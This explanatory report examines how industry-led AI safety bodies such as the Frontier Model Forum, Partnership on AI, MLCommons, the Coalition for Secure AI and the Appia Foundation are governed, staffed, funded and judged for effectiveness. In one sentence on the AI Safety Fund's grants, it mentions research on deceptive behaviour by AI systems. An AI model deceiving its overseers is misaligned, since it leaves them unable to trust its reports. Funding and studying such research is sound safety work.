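# How industry-led AI safety bodies are organised: staff, membership and the role of civil society

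## What is an industry-led AI safety body, and how is its effectiveness judged?

An industry-led AI safety body is a standing organisation in which competing artificial intelligence (AI) companies work together on making AI safer. These bodies write testing standards, share warnings about attacks and faults among members, and pay for outside research. The best known is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023. In autumn 2026 The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that three of those four companies were planning another, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight. "Frontier" in both names refers to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable level of their time.

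A body is industry-led if its founders, its money or the votes on its governing board come mainly from the companies whose conduct it addresses. The governing board has the final say over the body's budget, staff and published standards. A charity that teaches schoolchildren to program is not industry-led under this definition, even if all its money comes from technology companies, because it does not try to change how those companies behave.

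### Neighbouring kinds of organisation

Companies also found and fund lobby groups, which differ from safety bodies in that they try to change what legislators and officials do rather than what their own members do. One organisation can do both. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025), a study of how US competition law affects cooperation between AI developers, lists joint policy communication alongside information sharing among the activities the Forum can coordinate. Each activity therefore has to be judged separately, and a body that spends most of its budget on briefing governments is a lobby group, whatever it is called.

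Companies do not have the final vote in a formal standards organisation. At the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), company engineers sit on the drafting committees, but the members, one national standards body per country, vote on the text. Organisations far from the drafting then use the standards. For example, the Eswatini Standards Authority plans to use ISO/IEC 42001 on management systems and ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management in a new centre for assessing AI systems, according to allAfrica's *Eswatini, Aice Africa to Establish Ai Safety Centre*.

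A government AI safety institute is a public office that tests advanced models and advises on their risks. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes collaboration with industry as essential for testing the most advanced models before release, but also reports concern that such close ties make an institute less effective. An institute is not necessarily a regulator. When the Australian government announced in November 2026 that it would legislate mandatory protections for frontier AI, it proposed a separate regulator to enforce them and assigned the country's AI Safety Institute to supply technical expertise, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

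Corporate membership alone does not make a body industry-led. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16 companies that signed a set of voluntary AI commitments in 2023 and 2024. All 16 belonged to the US AI Safety Institute Consortium, but the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, had established it.

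In a multi-stakeholder initiative, companies and civil society share formal decision-making, sometimes with governments as well. Civil society means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, unions, consumer groups and charities. Academics form a separate group because a computer science professor and a trade union official seldom represent the same people. An advisory council does not count as shared decision-making if the board may ignore its advice. Much of the research on these initiatives concerns transnational ones, which are standing cross-border arrangements in which private actors help make or apply rules. The intergovernmental organisations that *International AI Institutions* surveys as models for governing AI differ in that their members are states.

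A self-regulatory organisation, a term from finance, is a private body that writes and enforces rules for its own industry, often under a public regulator. The companies behind the planned Standards Authority have looked at the American body that oversees brokers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a related design in which private bodies would develop standards, evaluations and audits, while a government office would authorise them and periodically review their licences. An ordinary industry-led body has no such government oversight, and the heaviest penalty it can impose is usually expulsion.

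The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that large technology companies launched in 2016, is hard to classify under these definitions. *The Role of Legal Frameworks in Shaping Ethical Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) lists it among industry-led initiatives, yet describes it as bringing together companies, academic institutions and civil society organisations. It is industry-led in that companies founded it, but its board also seats people from non-profit organisations, which makes it look like a multi-stakeholder initiative. The two definitions allow a body to be both. However, a body's current decisions depend on who votes rather than who founded it, so "multi-stakeholder initiative with industrial founders" is the more informative label once companies can no longer carry a decision by themselves. The Partnership fits this label better than the Forum does.

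### Why rivals set one up

Some accidents damage every company in an industry, including those that did nothing wrong. After the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, American reactor operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation and argues that frontier AI developers have the same motive, because a rare and heavily publicised catastrophe would hurt all their reputations. Shared reputation gave the nuclear operators a reason to cooperate, but in one episode the pressure came from a public authority. The same paper recounts how the Institute brought about the dismissal of two top executives at a plant owner by leaking damaging information to the federal regulator.

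Rivals also face the same technical problems. Felstead lists joint measures they could take: test each other's models, disclose near misses, pool computing power for safety work, or agree to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. One company's testers may catch a fault that another's miss out of habit. Competition discourages such cooperation, because safety work takes time and a developer that skips it gains on the others. Every company would be better off if all took care, yet each may expect to gain by taking less. A joint body can ease this problem by giving each member some assurance that the others are taking care too. It also makes free riding possible, where a member enjoys the reputation that membership brings without doing what membership requires.

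A less flattering motive is the wish to shape regulation or keep it away. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) cites the scholar Ben Wagner's warning about "ethics washing", in which companies adopt non-binding and often abstract ethical principles as a soft alternative to law. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, suspects nearly the opposite, that companies want rules that entrench the few firms already at the frontier. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that lobby for new regulation while asking for exemptions from competition law, and warned that this could look like "moat digging".

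Founders' motives are probably mixed, and they matter less to a body's effectiveness than critics tend to assume. A body whose founders hoped to prevent a law may still make its members safer, provided that legislators refrain from passing one only while the body is doing so.

### Four design choices

An industry-led AI safety body needs people to do its work between meetings. It can hire a secretariat, meaning permanent paid staff who run it, or borrow employees from its members. Borrowed engineers know the current models first-hand, but they later return to their employers and have reason to avoid embarrassing them. Permanent staff can follow up a missed promise with less awkwardness, but their salaries still come from the members, so how members pay matters as well as how many staff the body has.

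An industry-led body must also decide who may join. A body restricted to a few frontier developers can agree quickly and share sensitive material among people who know each other. But it leaves out other companies whose models may do harm, and standards written only by the largest firms may suit only those firms. Open membership covers more companies but also admits some that want little more than the public credit for belonging. Bodies usually address this with entry conditions, regular checks and a credible threat of expulsion.

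People outside the industry can have a vote, a right to comment, or no role. A seat does not guarantee influence. Pattberg and Widerberg (2015), in *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development*, report that leaving out important stakeholders can weaken a partnership, and that wide gaps in money, staff and information between its members can destroy trust. A small charity in a body with six technology companies has less of all three than the companies do.

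Finally, a body must decide what to keep secret. Few companies will describe a weakness in their own product if competitors, journalists or opposing lawyers will read about it, but outsiders cannot check claims about work they never see. Felstead notes that the Forum has published very few details of how its members exchange information, so it is unclear from the public record whether they exchange a lot or almost nothing.

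These choices constrain one another. A body set up to share unpatched vulnerabilities has good reason to limit its membership and what it publishes, which makes it a poor place for civil society to have a vote. That reason does not apply to a body that writes public standards.

### Output, outcome and impact

"Effective" can mean at least three things. Output is what a body produces, such as reports, standards, workshops and grants. Outcome is how its members' conduct changes. Impact is how much the harm it targets decreases. The terms come from the evaluation of aid projects and public programmes, where usage varies. INTRAC's *Outputs outcomes and impact* (2024), a guide for charities, notes that some evaluators count new knowledge after a training course as an output and others as an outcome. The distinction is easier to make for a safety body. What engineers learn about a testing method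 at a workshop is an output, and any resulting change in how their company tests is an outcome.

Zewo, the Swiss certifier of charities, uses a broader definition of impact, taken from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. It covers all long-term effects, including negative and unintended ones. For example, a standard could reduce accidents but also drive small competitors out of the market, and counting accidents would measure only the first effect.

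Suppose five developers set up a body to reduce break-ins by AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision. In two years the body publishes twenty reports and a standard for testing agents before release. All five members comply, but four already ran such tests, so only one changes its practice. Agents from a sixth developer, which never joined, cause most of the break-ins. Yearly break-ins rise from 60 to 96 as agents spread quickly. There would have been 100 without the body, and 40 if every developer had tested its agents and fixed the faults.

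Output is excellent here and outcome is thin. For impact, research on environmental treaties offers a formula, which Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal set out in their discussion of how to measure a regime's effects:

effectiveness = (actual performance − performance without the regime) ÷ (best collective result − performance without the regime)

The invented body scores (96 − 100) ÷ (40 − 100), or about 0.07, on a scale where 1 is the best that joint action could reach. It helped only slightly, so it would be wrong to call it a success based on its number of publications, or to conclude from comparing the first year with the last that it had made matters worse. The correct score depends on two numbers, 100 and 40, that nobody can observe.

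Pattberg and Widerberg define a partnership's effectiveness as its capacity to solve the problem it has taken on. They review an analysis of some 340 sustainable-development partnerships in a United Nations register. More than five years after the partnerships began, about 38 per cent had little or no measurable output. Of those that did produce something, about 42 per cent did work that had no direct relation to their stated goals. Around three in five partnerships (211) therefore failed on one of these two counts, before any assessment of their impact. International organisations and state agencies led most of the partnerships, so the figures do not apply directly to bodies that companies run.

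Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next, either. Kütting argues in *Distinguishing Between Institutional and Environmental Effectiveness in International Environmental Agreements* that the Mediterranean Action Plan, an agreement among coastal states, may have succeeded politically without a matching improvement in the environment.

### Why cause is hard to establish

To credit a body with a result, an evaluator has to work out what would have happened without it. Andonova and Faul require this when judging any partnership, along with tracing how the partnership influenced behaviour. Comparing members with non-members is unreliable because of selection effects, meaning differences between the two groups that existed before anyone joined. Careful companies, for example, may join because they already do most of what membership requires.

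Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, using 30 yes-or-no indicators and documents that the companies had published by the end of 2024. The six members of the Forum averaged 74.4 per cent and the ten other companies 40.7 per cent. Every member outscored every non-member, but this does not by itself show that the Forum raised its members' scores.

Several things besides the Forum's influence could produce that gap. The companies that signed the commitments in the first round, in July 2023, averaged 69.0 per cent, against 44.6 per cent for those that signed in September. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence, and the researchers suspect that the early signers' practices fitted the commitments better to begin with. All six Forum members were early signers. Four of them founded the Forum in the same month they signed, so there is no earlier period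 under the commitments to compare with their time as members. The scoring also gave credit for belonging to a forum that shares information on risks, largely on the basis of Forum membership, but that one indicator in thirty accounts for only about 3 points of the 34-point gap. A larger problem is that the scores measure disclosure, so a company gets no credit for precautions it doesn't publish.

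Money causes a similar confusion in comparisons between bodies rather than companies. In *Explaining variation in the effectiveness of transnational energy partnerships*, Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann (2011) combined data on 46 energy partnerships with ten case studies. They concluded that organisational structures and procedures mattered most for effectiveness, and that powerful partners might also help. But a rich founder can pay for both an office with staff and the projects that later count as results. Early success may also attract the funds that pay for a secretariat. In either case, we would expect staff and results to be correlated even if the staff did not improve the results.

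An evaluator can make a better comparison by tracking a company before and after it joins the body, alongside a similar company that stayed out, and looking for changes that disadvantage the member, such as a delayed release. There are so few frontier developers that even a careful comparison rests on a handful of cases. If the harm is a rare catastrophe, several years without one do not show whether the body is preventing disasters or doing nothing. For such harms, evidence can directly show at most that members changed their conduct, and any claim about impact needs a separate argument that the new conduct would prevent the catastrophe.

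## How are today's AI bodies organised?

Six American companies hold every seat on the Frontier Model Forum's board and fund the Forum through their fees. Other AI bodies give some control to non-profits, academics, or companies that buy AI rather than build it. Both kinds of body publish advice and tests but have little power to make a developer change a model.

### The Forum's legal form and board

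The Frontier Model Forum is registered under section 501(c)(6) of the US tax code, which exempts trade associations and chambers of commerce from income tax. These organisations exist to promote the common interests of a line of business, whereas charities, which come under section 501(c)(3), have to serve the public. The Forum's declared mission of advancing the safety and security of frontier AI is a public purpose, but its legal form would also allow it to work for its members' commercial interests.

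Trade associations may lobby far more freely than charities, but the Frontier Model Forum states that it does not lobby at all. Its *Publications* list, whose latest entry dates from July 2026, includes five comments to US government bodies and one appearance before a subcommittee of the House of Representatives. These are consistent with the Forum's statement because the main federal lobbying law generally does not count congressional testimony or replies to a public request for comment as lobbying. The same list contains 24 briefs, reports and research updates, so the comments are a small part of the Forum's work.

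An operating board of member representatives oversees the Frontier Model Forum's executive director. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* names six representatives, one each from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Judging by their job titles, four work in policy or public affairs. The other two are Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer and a director from Amazon's cloud division. None of the six titles suggests that its holder runs model training or testing. Policy staff know which commitments their company's lawyers will accept, which suits a body that mostly publishes guidance, but they are probably less able to promise that an engineering team will delay a release.

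Neither the annual report nor the Forum's web page on governance explains whether the six-member board decides by majority or needs unanimity. If it needs unanimity, one company can block a paper that would make its own practice look inadequate. In 2023 the founders promised a charter, which might settle the question, but the Forum's list of publications does not include one.

### Staff and money

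Chris Meserole has been the Forum's executive director since October 2023. He came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where he had led an initiative on AI and technology, according to VOI's *Artificial Intelligence Security Forum Launches First Director, Chris Meserole*. The Forum's secretariat is therefore led by someone who does not work for a member, but its annual report omits how many people work under him. The number is probably public, because US tax-exempt organisations of this size have to report it in a public annual return.

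Job advertisements give some idea of what the staff do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Head of AI Safety* describes a post that involves organising workshops with specialists from the member firms and overseeing the drafting, revision and publication of guidelines and research briefs. So the companies supply much of the technical knowledge and the secretariat turns it into a text. A second Forum advertisement, *Operations Manager*, covers finances, contractors and events. Any permanent body needs someone to do this work, and it takes up a large share of a small body's budget.

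The Frontier Model Forum has a small budget, reporting operating revenue of $2 million for the 2024 financial year and $3 million for 2025. In one of those years, it spent 55 per cent of its outgoings on programmes, 42 per cent on administration and 3 per cent on "development", which in non-profit accounts usually means fundraising. In the other, the shares were 61, 35 and 4 per cent. At an assumed $200,000 per person, including taxes and benefits, the Forum's entire 2025 revenue would have paid for 15 staff, so the real number is probably lower.

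The Frontier Model Forum lists only member fees as a source of funds. If the six companies shared the 2025 revenue equally, each paid about $500,000. The Forum does not publish its fee scale, so some companies may well pay more than others. Because the Forum depends on six payers, losing one would hurt its finances, and a director planning to criticise a member would have to consider that risk.

### Who can join

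To join the Forum, a company must show that it has the expertise and resources to develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a track record on safety, which it can demonstrate through documents, internal review processes and research. Finally, it must clearly intend to contribute to the Forum's work.

For membership purposes, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The comparison can use ordinary performance benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. If the best model on the market a year ago scored 60 on the usual benchmarks and the best one today scores 90, a new model that scores 61 counts as a frontier model. The Forum says it chose a definition broader than the current state of the art to include more companies that could contribute.

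The safety criterion is harder to apply because it contains no threshold. A 2024 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page also requires members to acknowledge publicly that frontier models pose risks, which most large developers could easily do. The published criteria do not specify who judges an applicant's record. If the board does, a company's competitors decide whether it is safe enough to join them. The criteria cover only admission and include no later checks or grounds for expulsion, which are the usual defences against free riding.

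Amazon and Meta joined the four founders in May 2024, and the Forum's news list records no new member since. xAI and Nvidia are outside the Forum, the industry's main safety body, although the US government treats both as major AI developers. In September 2026 the White House obtained a set of safety promises, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, from xAI, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball does not name Amazon or Microsoft, both Forum members, among the signatories. The Forum also has no member with headquarters in Europe or China, so it lacks Mistral and DeepSeek.

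The Forum's publications don't make clear whether any of these companies applied. A developer may stay out because it fails the safety criterion, expects little benefit, or does not want to discuss its weaknesses with rivals. The first reason would be a sign that the entry rule works, but the other two would mean that the Forum misses companies whose conduct it might have improved.

### What the Forum publishes

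The annual report describes four workstreams. AI-Bio covers models that could help someone make a biological weapon, and AI-Cyber covers the use of models to attack or defend computer systems. AI Security covers protecting the models themselves, for instance against theft. The fourth covers frontier AI frameworks, the documents in which a developer sets out how it will assess and manage the most severe risks from its models. By April 2026 the menu of the Frontier Model Forum's website also listed AI-Nuclear. The programme does not cover harms such as discrimination, job losses and the misuse of personal data.

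Between October 2023 and July 2026 the Forum published 18 issue briefs (short papers on a single topic). It also published five longer technical reports, four of them in 2025, and one research update on nuclear security. The pace has risen from one paper in 2023 to seven in 2024, eight in 2025 and eight in the first seven months of 2026.

The Frontier Model Forum says it convened a biosafety working group every two months, in which specialists from inside and outside the member companies discussed threats, tests and safeguards. One resulting brief, from March 2025, proposes three levels of disclosure for the results of biological safety tests. Companies would publish some information, share some only with trusted experts and keep the rest private, because a detailed account of what a model can do might help an attacker. A brief from May 2025 describes an emerging consensus on when a model's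 biological capabilities call for further assessment or stronger safeguards.

These are useful subjects, and a shared threshold could stop companies from using the same word for different levels of danger. But the papers are cautious. Eight of the 18 briefs have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in the title, and the annual report presents the 2024 brief on security as a baseline account of how firms currently approach it. Such a paper can help a newcomer catch up, but a company that already follows the practices in it would have to change little. The caution may reflect honest uncertainty, since nobody knows yet which tests work. The papers would probably also be cautious if six competitors had to agree on every sentence, and we can't tell from the published texts alone which explanation is right.

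In March 2025 the Forum's members also signed an agreement to share information privately about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, so a count of its papers understates what it does.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Forum also helps pay for outside research through the AI Safety Fund. The Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* put the fund at more than $10 million in October 2023, and the annual report later gives $12 million. The money came from the four founding companies, three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum does not publish how much each gave. Amazon and Meta are not listed as supporters.

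In its first round, the fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients for work on biosafety tests, dangerous capabilities and deceptive behaviour by AI systems. In its second, in November 2025, it gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients for work on subjects including cybersecurity and the evaluation of AI agents. The two rounds total at least $9.2 million, about three times the Forum's operating revenue for 2025. If research grants make developers safer, the fund may be the most valuable thing the Forum has done.

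Two grants from the fund paid for tests for developers to use. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions with images that measures how well a model can help someone solve practical problems in virus research. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies' safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can obtain it. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, but at the time of the annual report it had not released them, pending a review of whether the prompts themselves would be dangerous. Both tests are outputs in the sense used above, whereas an outcome would be a developer holding back a model because of a test result.

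Control of the fund has moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, a separate non-profit, managed it at first, but the Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was winding down. A board of company representatives oversees the Forum, which now pays outsiders to study those companies' products. The annual report does not describe how the Forum chooses grantees, and no published rule keeps the board out of the selection. The list of funded projects does not suggest interference, but an independent manager would have been better protection against it.

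### The advisory board that the founders promised

When the four companies announced the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, they said it would set up an advisory board "over the coming months", made up of people with diverse backgrounds and perspectives, to help guide its strategy and priorities. They also planned to consult civil society and governments "in the coming weeks" about the Forum's work and ways to collaborate. VOI reported that when the companies appointed Meserole in October, they again promised an advisory board in the coming months.

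Three years later there is no public sign of the advisory board. The Forum's governance page describes an executive director and an operating board, and the annual report names only the six company representatives. The Forum's news list includes two rounds of grants and two new members, but no advisory board. The Forum may have informal advisers, but advisers it has not announced cannot show outsiders that somebody other than the companies is watching, which is one purpose of a board with diverse members. The companies most likely dropped the plan or let it lapse, and they have not published a reason.

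It is less clear what happened to the consultation. The news list includes no consultation, and the publications include no summary of responses. But the Forum does talk to outsiders. External specialists joined the biosafety meetings, and at a summit in France in February 2025 the Forum hosted a panel on safety frameworks that included Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In his annual letter, Meserole thanks experts from civil society, among others, for their time.

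This is a narrower role than the launch text implied. The Forum chooses the topic and invites individuals for their knowledge of pathogens or model testing. An advisory board would have commented on strategy and priorities, including whether the Forum should concentrate on weapons and cyberattacks at all. A defender of the Forum could answer that advisers without a vote seldom change much, and a company board could indeed have ignored their advice. The defender could also argue that some of the Forum's subjects are too dangerous for wide discussion, but this argument is weaker because an advisory board would only have discussed priorities.

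### Partnership on AI and MLCommons

When the Forum launched in 2023, it praised two older organisations, the Partnership on AI and MLCommons, and promised to support them. Both admit far more people than the Forum does.

The Partnership on AI is a 501(c)(3) charity with a permanent staff under a chief executive. Companies and philanthropic foundations fund it, and its partners include media organisations. Its founding companies promised corporate and non-corporate members equal representation on its board. Non-profit members have a formal way to shape the agenda, although the digital rights group Access Now left in 2020.

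The Partnership works on different subjects from the Forum. In 2023 it published practices for the responsible use of synthetic media, such as AI-generated video, and guidance on releasing foundation models safely. Its *Closing the Assurance Divide* (2026) is about assurance, the work of checking that AI systems deserve trust, in developing countries. It recommends that each country use its own national risk assessment to decide what to check, and choose methods, such as audits or certification, that suit local conditions. It also calls for investment in skills and infrastructure, and for partnerships that give the Global South more of a voice.

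Six frontier developers meeting alone would be unlikely to choose a topic like how developing countries can build institutions. The Partnership started with a broader mission and attracted people who cared about it, so the non-profit members on its board may be as much an effect of its broad interests as a cause. The drawback of this breadth is that a report on such a topic is useful mainly to governments and funders, and gives a frontier developer little guidance on its next model.

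MLCommons is a non-profit association of companies and academics that produces benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI systems. It grew out of MLPerf, a set of tests of how fast computers train and run AI models. It has an executive director and staff, and most of its income comes from membership fees. Engineers and researchers do the technical work in working groups, which are open to company staff, academics and people from non-profits.

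One of these groups developed AILuminate, a safety benchmark that MLCommons released in December 2024. The test sends a chatbot thousands of prompts in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime and self-harm, and grades the system by how often it responds unsafely. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts hidden so that developers cannot train a model to pass. Unlike the Forum's papers, AILuminate gives named products a public grade. A poor grade can embarrass a company, whether or not it helped to write the test. But a benchmark covers only what its writers can turn into prompts and score, so a good grade is little evidence that a developer protects its model from theft, for example.

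### Bodies inside larger foundations

A new body can save time by becoming part of an existing organisation that already has lawyers, accountants and rules on intellectual property. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies took this approach in July 2024, when they launched the Coalition for Secure AI as a project of OASIS Open, a non-profit that hosts the development of technical standards. Sponsoring companies fund the Coalition and sit on its governing board, and a technical steering committee directs the work. People outside the sponsoring companies can contribute to drafts. The Coalition publishes guidance and tools for securing AI systems, for example on checking where a model's components came from. OpenAI takes part, according to its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*.

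The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source software projects, announced the newer Appia Foundation on 17 June 2026. Appia is part of the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation, which supplies legal infrastructure and support staff to groups that write specifications, but it has its own executive director, Craig Shank. Six of its 13 initial members are companies that mainly use AI in their own products and operations: Ericsson, Mastercard, Mitsubishi Electric, Omron, Schneider Electric and Siemens. Another four (Arm, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) provide models, platforms or chips. The other three are Nemko and Naaia, which work on assessing AI systems, and Armilla AI, which insures them.

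Appia plans to translate general standards, such as those of ISO, into criteria that an assessor can check. Clubic's *Comment la fondation Appia (ARM, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft...) compte imposer ses règles* gives the example of a recruitment tool. One company develops the language model, a second adapts it to assess candidates, a contractor connects it to the employer's personnel system and the employer configures it. When a rejected candidate asks how the tool reached its decision, it may be unclear who has to answer. Under Appia's design, each company would show conformity only for the part it controls. Each would pass its evidence to the next, so the employer would not have to test the language model again.

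Members write the specifications in working groups that any member can join. The Appia Foundation has three membership tiers. General members help to direct the whole portfolio of work, and contributors take part in particular workstreams. The Steering tier is the least transparent. A Steering Committee will decide, for instance, whether Appia should develop its own certification schemes, but in its published questions and answers Appia invites newcomers only to the other two tiers and does not explain how a company gets a seat on the committee. Joining at some level seems easy enough, since OPAQUE (2026), which sells confidential computing technology, announced its membership within a month of the launch.

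An industry body can be open to many members while a few of them control its work. The Agentic AI Foundation, another Linux Foundation project, works on technical standards for AI agents rather than on safety, and OPAQUE reports that it has more than 200 members. The foundation says its board appointed a technical committee with one representative from each of the eight members in the top "Platinum" tier. That committee defines the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. If Appia follows this pattern, small companies will be able to comment on drafts, but the largest companies will decide which drafts to begin.

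Clubic observes that Appia's founders are writing rules they will have to follow themselves. The Forum's founders did the same, but the companies at Appia have more varied interests. Siemens buys models from companies like OpenAI and would suffer if they were unreliable, so it has a reason to ask for strict criteria. An insurer wants evidence that predicts losses. The assessors have a less clear interest in strictness. Nemko Digital (2026) expects the specifications to strengthen all four areas of its business, including help with audits and trust marks, so it would benefit from widespread assessment but not necessarily from demanding assessment. None of the 13 represents the rejected candidate. Appia intends to form an advisory board for academia, government and civil society, much as the Forum did in 2023.

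### The five bodies compared

In the table, "undisclosed" means that the body's main public documents leave the point out.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Partnership on AI | MLCommons | Coalition for Secure AI | Appia Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | US trade association, 501(c)(6) | US charity, 501(c)(3) | Non-profit association | Project of OASIS Open | Project under the Linux Foundation's Joint Development Foundation |
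| Who votes | Six company representatives; voting rule undisclosed | Board members from companies and non-profits | Board; working groups do the technical work | Board of sponsors; technical steering committee | Steering Committee; how members get seats undisclosed |
| Paid staff | Executive director and staff; number undisclosed | Chief executive and staff | Executive director and staff | Support from the host | Executive director, with support from the host; number undisclosed |
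| Funding | Member fees; revenue of $3 million in 2025 | Companies and philanthropic foundations | Mostly membership fees | Sponsors | Three membership tiers; fees undisclosed |
| Entry rule | Frontier capability, safety record, intention to contribute | Open to companies, non-profits, universities and media | Open to companies and academics | Companies sponsor; others may contribute | General and contributor tiers open; steering tier undisclosed |
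| Civil-society role | No vote; individual experts by invitation | Board seats and membership | Can join working groups | Can contribute to drafts | Advisory board planned |
| Main output | Briefs, technical reports, research grants | Guidance and policy reports | Benchmarks, including AILuminate | Security guidance and tools | White paper; specifications in preparation |

### Whether anything binds the members

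Nothing in the Forum's public documents requires members to follow its briefs. A member could help write a paper on security practices, ignore it and remain a member. The Partnership on AI's guidance is voluntary too. Companies that endorsed its practices for synthetic media have written case studies on how they applied them. These case studies expose the companies to some criticism but carry no penalty. The Coalition for Secure AI offers advice that anyone may use or ignore.

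MLCommons has stricter rules, but they cover a small area. A company that submits results to MLPerf has to run the test as prescribed, competitors examine its submission before publication, and MLCommons can reject a result that breaks the rules. Companies don't have to submit, but the arrangement works because buyers of computer chips look at the scores and question why a company has none.

Appia hopes for something similar. The Appia Foundation says that conformity is a technical result rather than a legal status, and it claims no regulatory authority. But a customer can write a voluntary specification into a contract, and the Linux Foundation notes that companies already ask suppliers for evidence of trustworthy AI. If Siemens and Mastercard bought only from suppliers that met Appia's criteria, a developer would have to meet those criteria to sell to them. For now this is a plan. Nemko's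 timetable scheduled the detailed specifications for release in August 2026, and members were still drafting them in June.

Customer pressure works best against harms that customers notice and pay for. An employer may be sued if its recruitment tool discriminates, so it has good reason to demand evidence that the tool doesn't. It loses little if the same underlying model helps a stranger make a pathogen, so it has no particular reason to pay extra for protection against that. The Forum concentrates on dangers of this second kind, but it has no customers among its members and no published rule that would substitute for customer pressure.

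Some of the Forum's members seem to want a body with a different task. The Forum's mandate is to identify good practice and support the development of standards, not to issue them. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their separate Standards Authority by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, according to The Information. OpenAI would then belong to the Forum, Appia, the Coalition for Secure AI and the new authority, and could take a proposal to whichever was most likely to accept it.

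## Why do companies join, and does membership change what they do?

Joining a safety body takes money and staff time, and a company could adopt most of the same precautions on its own. The political scientists Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash use club theory to explain why a company might join anyway. A club good is something that many people can share without using it up, but that the owner can deny to anyone who hasn't paid, such as a half-empty private swimming pool. Their book *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* treats the good name of a voluntary environmental programme as a club good. A factory that cuts its pollution alone has to convince each customer, neighbour and inspector separately, whereas a member of a respected programme can point to a name they already trust.

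The value of that name depends on what the programme requires of its members. Stricter entry rules let outsiders infer more from membership, but they also reduce the number of members by keeping out companies that find joining too expensive. In a later book, *The Voluntary Environmentalists*, Potoski and Prakash separate a company's decision to join from its later decision to keep the rules or shirk them. They expect the second decision to depend on whether the club monitors its members and enforces its rules, because weak monitoring encourages free riding.

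### When keeping the rules pays

Suppose that membership is worth 10 to a company, in millions of dollars a year, and that following the rules costs 6. A member that cheats saves the 6. If the club catches it, the club expels it and the company loses the 10. Let p be the chance that the club catches a cheat. The two choices then pay, on average:

complying: 10 − 6 = 4

cheating: 10 × (1 − p)

Cheating and complying pay the same when p, the share of cheats the club catches, is 0.6, so a company that cares only about money will comply only if the club catches at least six cheats in ten. If it catches three in ten, cheating pays 7 and complying still pays 4.

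Now suppose the club also fines a cheat 5. Cheating pays 10 × (1 − p) − 5p, and the company complies once p reaches 0.4. In general, it complies if

p ≥ cost of compliance ÷ (value of membership + fine)

A club that tightens its rules therefore needs better monitoring, unless its reputation also improves. Suppose membership is worth 10 and there is no fine. If the cost of compliance rises from 6 to 9, the club has to catch nine cheats in ten instead of six. But if the stricter rules also raise the value of membership to 15, catching six in ten is still enough.

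Companies also differ in how much they value the club's name. One that values it at 5 would never join and comply, since complying costs 6, but it might join and cheat. With p at 0.6 and no fine, cheating would earn it 2, so monitoring that makes the first company comply does not deter the second from joining. The club can refuse such applicants if it can recognise them, or it can fine members that cheat. With the fine of 5, joining to cheat is no longer profitable once p reaches 0.5.

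If the club does neither, members who cheat damage its reputation for everyone. Once that reputation's value falls from 10 to 5, an honest member loses 1 a year by staying and will either leave or start cheating too.

The example leaves out some reasons a member might comply without the threat of punishment. Managers may fear embarrassment in front of their peers, or come to believe in the rules. They may also learn methods from other members that save their company money. For more than a decade, the chemical industry ran a programme that relied almost entirely on such motives, and economists have measured how its members' pollution changed.

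### Responsible Care

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Favourable opinion of chemical companies fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990, and industry polls found that only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another. In 1989 the main American trade association, now called the American Chemistry Council, launched a programme named Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Nash, who studied the environmental codes of American trade associations, observes that such codes emerged in industries that citizens and governments thought unsafe or lacking in self-control.

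Responsible Care had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes specified what companies should organise, but each company set its own targets. For example, the pollution code called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so even a very small reduction could have satisfied it. Every year each member assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled none for this in the programme's first decade, so the chance of losing membership, in the terms of the worked example, was close to zero.

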